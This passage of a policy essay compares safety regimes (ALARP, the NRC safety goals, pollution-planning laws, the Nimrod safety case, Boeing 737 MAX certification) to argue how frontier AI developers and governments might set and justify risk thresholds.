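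Koessler and colleagues cite complaints that ALARP is vague, and that it makes companies too cautious and stifles innovation. Practitioners also appear to disagree about the numerical targets, judging by the title of Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues' *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. But these critics can at least point to a published limit and a regulator's decision.

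### Safety goals for nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided how much risk from nuclear power to accept by comparing it with the risks people already face. It set two goals for people living near a plant. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying promptly in an accident, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer.

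For example, if other accidents kill 5 in every 10,000 people a year, the limit for prompt deaths from reactor accidents is 0.1% of that, or 1 in 2 million a year.

Before adopting these goals, the commission held two public workshops in 1981 and four public meetings in 1982, collected comments, and then spent two years evaluating the goals, according to NRC's *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2001). Many in the industry thought 1% would be more appropriate than 0.1%, but the commission kept 0.1% when it adopted the policy in 1986.

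NRC staff used the goals when deciding whether existing plants needed new safety equipment. The goals were not a regulation, so a plant that missed one did not automatically have to close. The numerical goals served as a check on the detailed rules, and some researchers now propose a similar approach for AI.

### Letting firms write their own plans

Management-based regulation leaves even more to the company. Bennear (2007) explains in *Are management-based regulations effective?* that the regulator requires each firm to study its own risks and write a plan for reducing them, without imposing a method or a result. California's law on AI frameworks works in much the same way.

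Some evidence suggests that this approach can change behaviour. In the 1990s, 14 US states required factories to plan how they would control toxic chemicals. EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (2004), which followed just over 31,000 plants across the country, reports that plants required to plan cut their toxic releases by more than those that were not, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. A separate study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, also found that pollution-prevention programmes affected releases.

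The comparison over time is stronger evidence than a count of clean and dirty factories. But states chose whether to adopt the laws, and those that did may also have had residents or officials who pressed factories to clean up in other ways.

The same research project found that the data can overstate reductions in releases, because factories had to report only if they used more than a set amount of a chemical. Suppose the limit is 10,000 pounds, and a factory reduces its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900 while its releases fall from 2,000 pounds to 1,900. The factory no longer has to report, so its recorded releases fall by 2,000 pounds, although its actual releases fall by only 100. In Massachusetts, this effect may account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in releases.

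EPA's account describes a model in which management-based regulation is likely to be cheaper than the alternatives when firms differ greatly, when the risk is uncertain and hard to measure, and when a regulator would need a lot of information to write detailed rules. Much of this applies to frontier AI. But the factories also produced a number every year that outsiders could use to see whether the plans had worked. No comparable figure exists for the risk of an AI catastrophe, and because a developer with a bad plan could avoid one by luck, a record of zero catastrophes would not show that the plan was good.

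### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, should have identified this danger.

The government commissioned a review from the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the executive summary of *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which is reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

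BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis, a team at the Ministry of Defence completed it, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell the ministry how many gaps remained. BAE had not finished analysing the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft, and the ministry's team later rated it "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports.

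On paper, the Nimrod safety review was fairly accountable. One organisation wrote the argument that the aircraft was safe, the customer had to accept it, and an outside organisation advised. But all three assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the review as paperwork.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists broader faults in military safety cases. The people who wrote them tried to prove that equipment was safe when they should have looked for ways it might be unsafe. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, but not whether the argument was sound. Anthropic's annual compliance review has the same limitation.

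Haddon-Cave nevertheless considered safety cases "invaluable" and recommended keeping them under the name "risk cases". He wanted shorter documents and a major role for the crews and engineers who knew the aircraft. At RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, few of those people had known the safety case existed.

He also wanted the work done in-house, because he objected to consultants who wrote the case for a fee and might never have seen the aircraft. He wanted an independent airworthiness authority to oversee the system, and the government agreed to create one, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). His preference for in-house work therefore doesn't necessarily count against bringing outside evaluators into AI companies.

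### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 MAX model in March 2017. One 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down until the pilots lost control. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

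Aviation has one of the strictest numerical tolerances of any industry. In the United States, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. But a calculation of this kind depends on its assumptions. In an invented example, a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, and engineers assume that pilots will recover in all but 1 in 10,000 cases:

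> 1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a billion

The design just meets the limit. If pilots actually fail to recover half the time, the probability is 1 in 200,000, which is 5,000 times the limit.

The assumption about pilots also mattered in the real case. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator, with a result he considered catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers about this, and the rules did not require it to.

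The FAA also delegated part of its certification work to Boeing employees known as authorized representatives, who were supposed to look after the regulator's interests. According to Business Jet Traveler, congressional investigators documented several cases in which these representatives did not pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer. One raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but not with the FAA.

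*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames the crashes on Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The staff took this as evidence that the regulations were flawed, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in five months.

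Regulators find it hard to avoid delegating when the company employs most of the people who understand the technology. AI companies have the same advantage in expertise over regulators, and perhaps a greater one. The 737 MAX is therefore a warning about any regulator relying on a company's staff to report problems unprompted.

### What the accountable arrangements share

| Arrangement | Stated tolerance | Who could refuse | What outsiders could examine |
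|---|---|---|---|
| **British ALARP law** | 1 in 10,000 a year for the public near a nuclear plant | The regulator | Published limits and instructions to inspectors |
| **US nuclear safety goals** | 0.1% of comparable risks | The regulator, when it licenses a plant | Published goals and public consultation |
| **State pollution plans** | None | Varied by state | Yearly data on releases |
| **Nimrod safety case** | Categories such as "Tolerable" | The Ministry of Defence | Very little until the accident |
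| **Boeing 737 MAX** | 1 in a billion per flight hour | The FAA, with some work delegated to Boeing | Much of the evidence only after the crashes |

The two better arrangements combine a published tolerance, a reviewer who can refuse approval, and a record that outsiders can examine. The arrangements that failed also had some of these features. The 737 MAX lacked a reviewer with the full evidence and no stake in the decision. The Nimrod's reviewers had access to the reports but did not read them properly.

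Both failures led to thorough inquiries. The House committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. Haddon-Cave's executive summary assigns responsibility to ten people by their posts. An AI developer has more reason to keep an honest record if it expects a similar investigation, even if nobody reads the record beforehand.

Inquiries after an accident are a poor substitute for review beforehand, especially for AI. Regulators could ground the 737 MAX after the second crash, but nobody can recall an AI model once its weights are public.

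This comparison is limited partly because inquiries follow disasters, so the faults of Nimrod's safety case are much better documented than the merits of one that prevented an accident.

### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues, who worked at GovAI, propose that AI developers, like other industries, state how much risk they will tolerate, which they call a risk threshold. Developers scored poorly on this in SaferAI's study of their frameworks.

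A developer could use a risk threshold directly by estimating a model's risk before release and comparing the estimate with the threshold. If the estimate was too high, the developer would add safeguards and estimate the risk again. Exceeding the threshold could also require the developer to notify its board or a regulator, who might be able to veto the release, or to run extra tests with outside evaluators.

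A developer could also use the risk threshold indirectly, to set its capability thresholds. It would first choose the tolerable level of risk, then use its threat model to work out which level of capability would push the risk past that limit.

Suppose, as another invented example, that 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The expected number of attacks is then 0.002 a year. If an AI model is allowed to add at most another 0.002, it could raise each group's chance from 1 to 2 in 10,000. The capability threshold should be set at the level of ability that would cause this increase. If safeguards reliably kept 18 of the 20 groups from using the model, the model could raise the chance for each of the other two by 10 in 10,000 and stay within the limit.

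This would require a developer to explain why it set its capability threshold where it did. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies tend to ask whether an ability could cause a disaster and pay less attention to how likely that is. This can make thresholds too strict or too lax. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let a company compare its biological and cyber risks and spend its safety budget where it reduces risk the most.

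It also matters whether a limit covers one danger or several. American rocket launches used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, such as explosive debris. The regulator replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. AI frameworks assess each danger separately, so a model could pass every assessment even if the combined risk was higher than anyone would have approved.

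### Can anyone estimate the probabilities?

The main objection, from the Frontier Model Forum, is that AI has too little accident history for anyone to estimate these risks well enough. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. An estimate based on so little evidence can make a guess look scientific, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to guess low.

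Koessler and colleagues largely accept this. For now, they recommend using risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, and keeping capability thresholds as the main trigger. They also suggest ways to improve the estimates, such as collecting data on near misses and assigning parts of the problem to different assessors. One expert might estimate how likely a group is to acquire a pathogen, and another how likely the group is to release it successfully.

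Splitting a risk estimate into steps and giving each to a different assessor makes it harder for one person to steer the result, but errors can still multiply. If five assessors each underestimate their step by a factor of two, the final estimate is too low by a factor of 32 (2⁵).

They reply, more persuasively, that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. A written estimate would at least give outsiders a figure to dispute, such as the 20 groups a year in the example above.

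A threshold that only informs a decision will not stop a company that has decided to go ahead. Its value for accountability depends on whether the company publishes its risk estimate and explains why it overrode the threshold.

Better estimates would still not determine how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry. An AI company looking for a precedent could therefore choose between limits that differ by a factor of 100,000. This is one reason Koessler and colleagues think governments have the most legitimacy to set the limit. The NRC took about five years to settle on its 0.1% figure. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a government would probably have to begin with a provisional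 limit and revise it as evidence came in.
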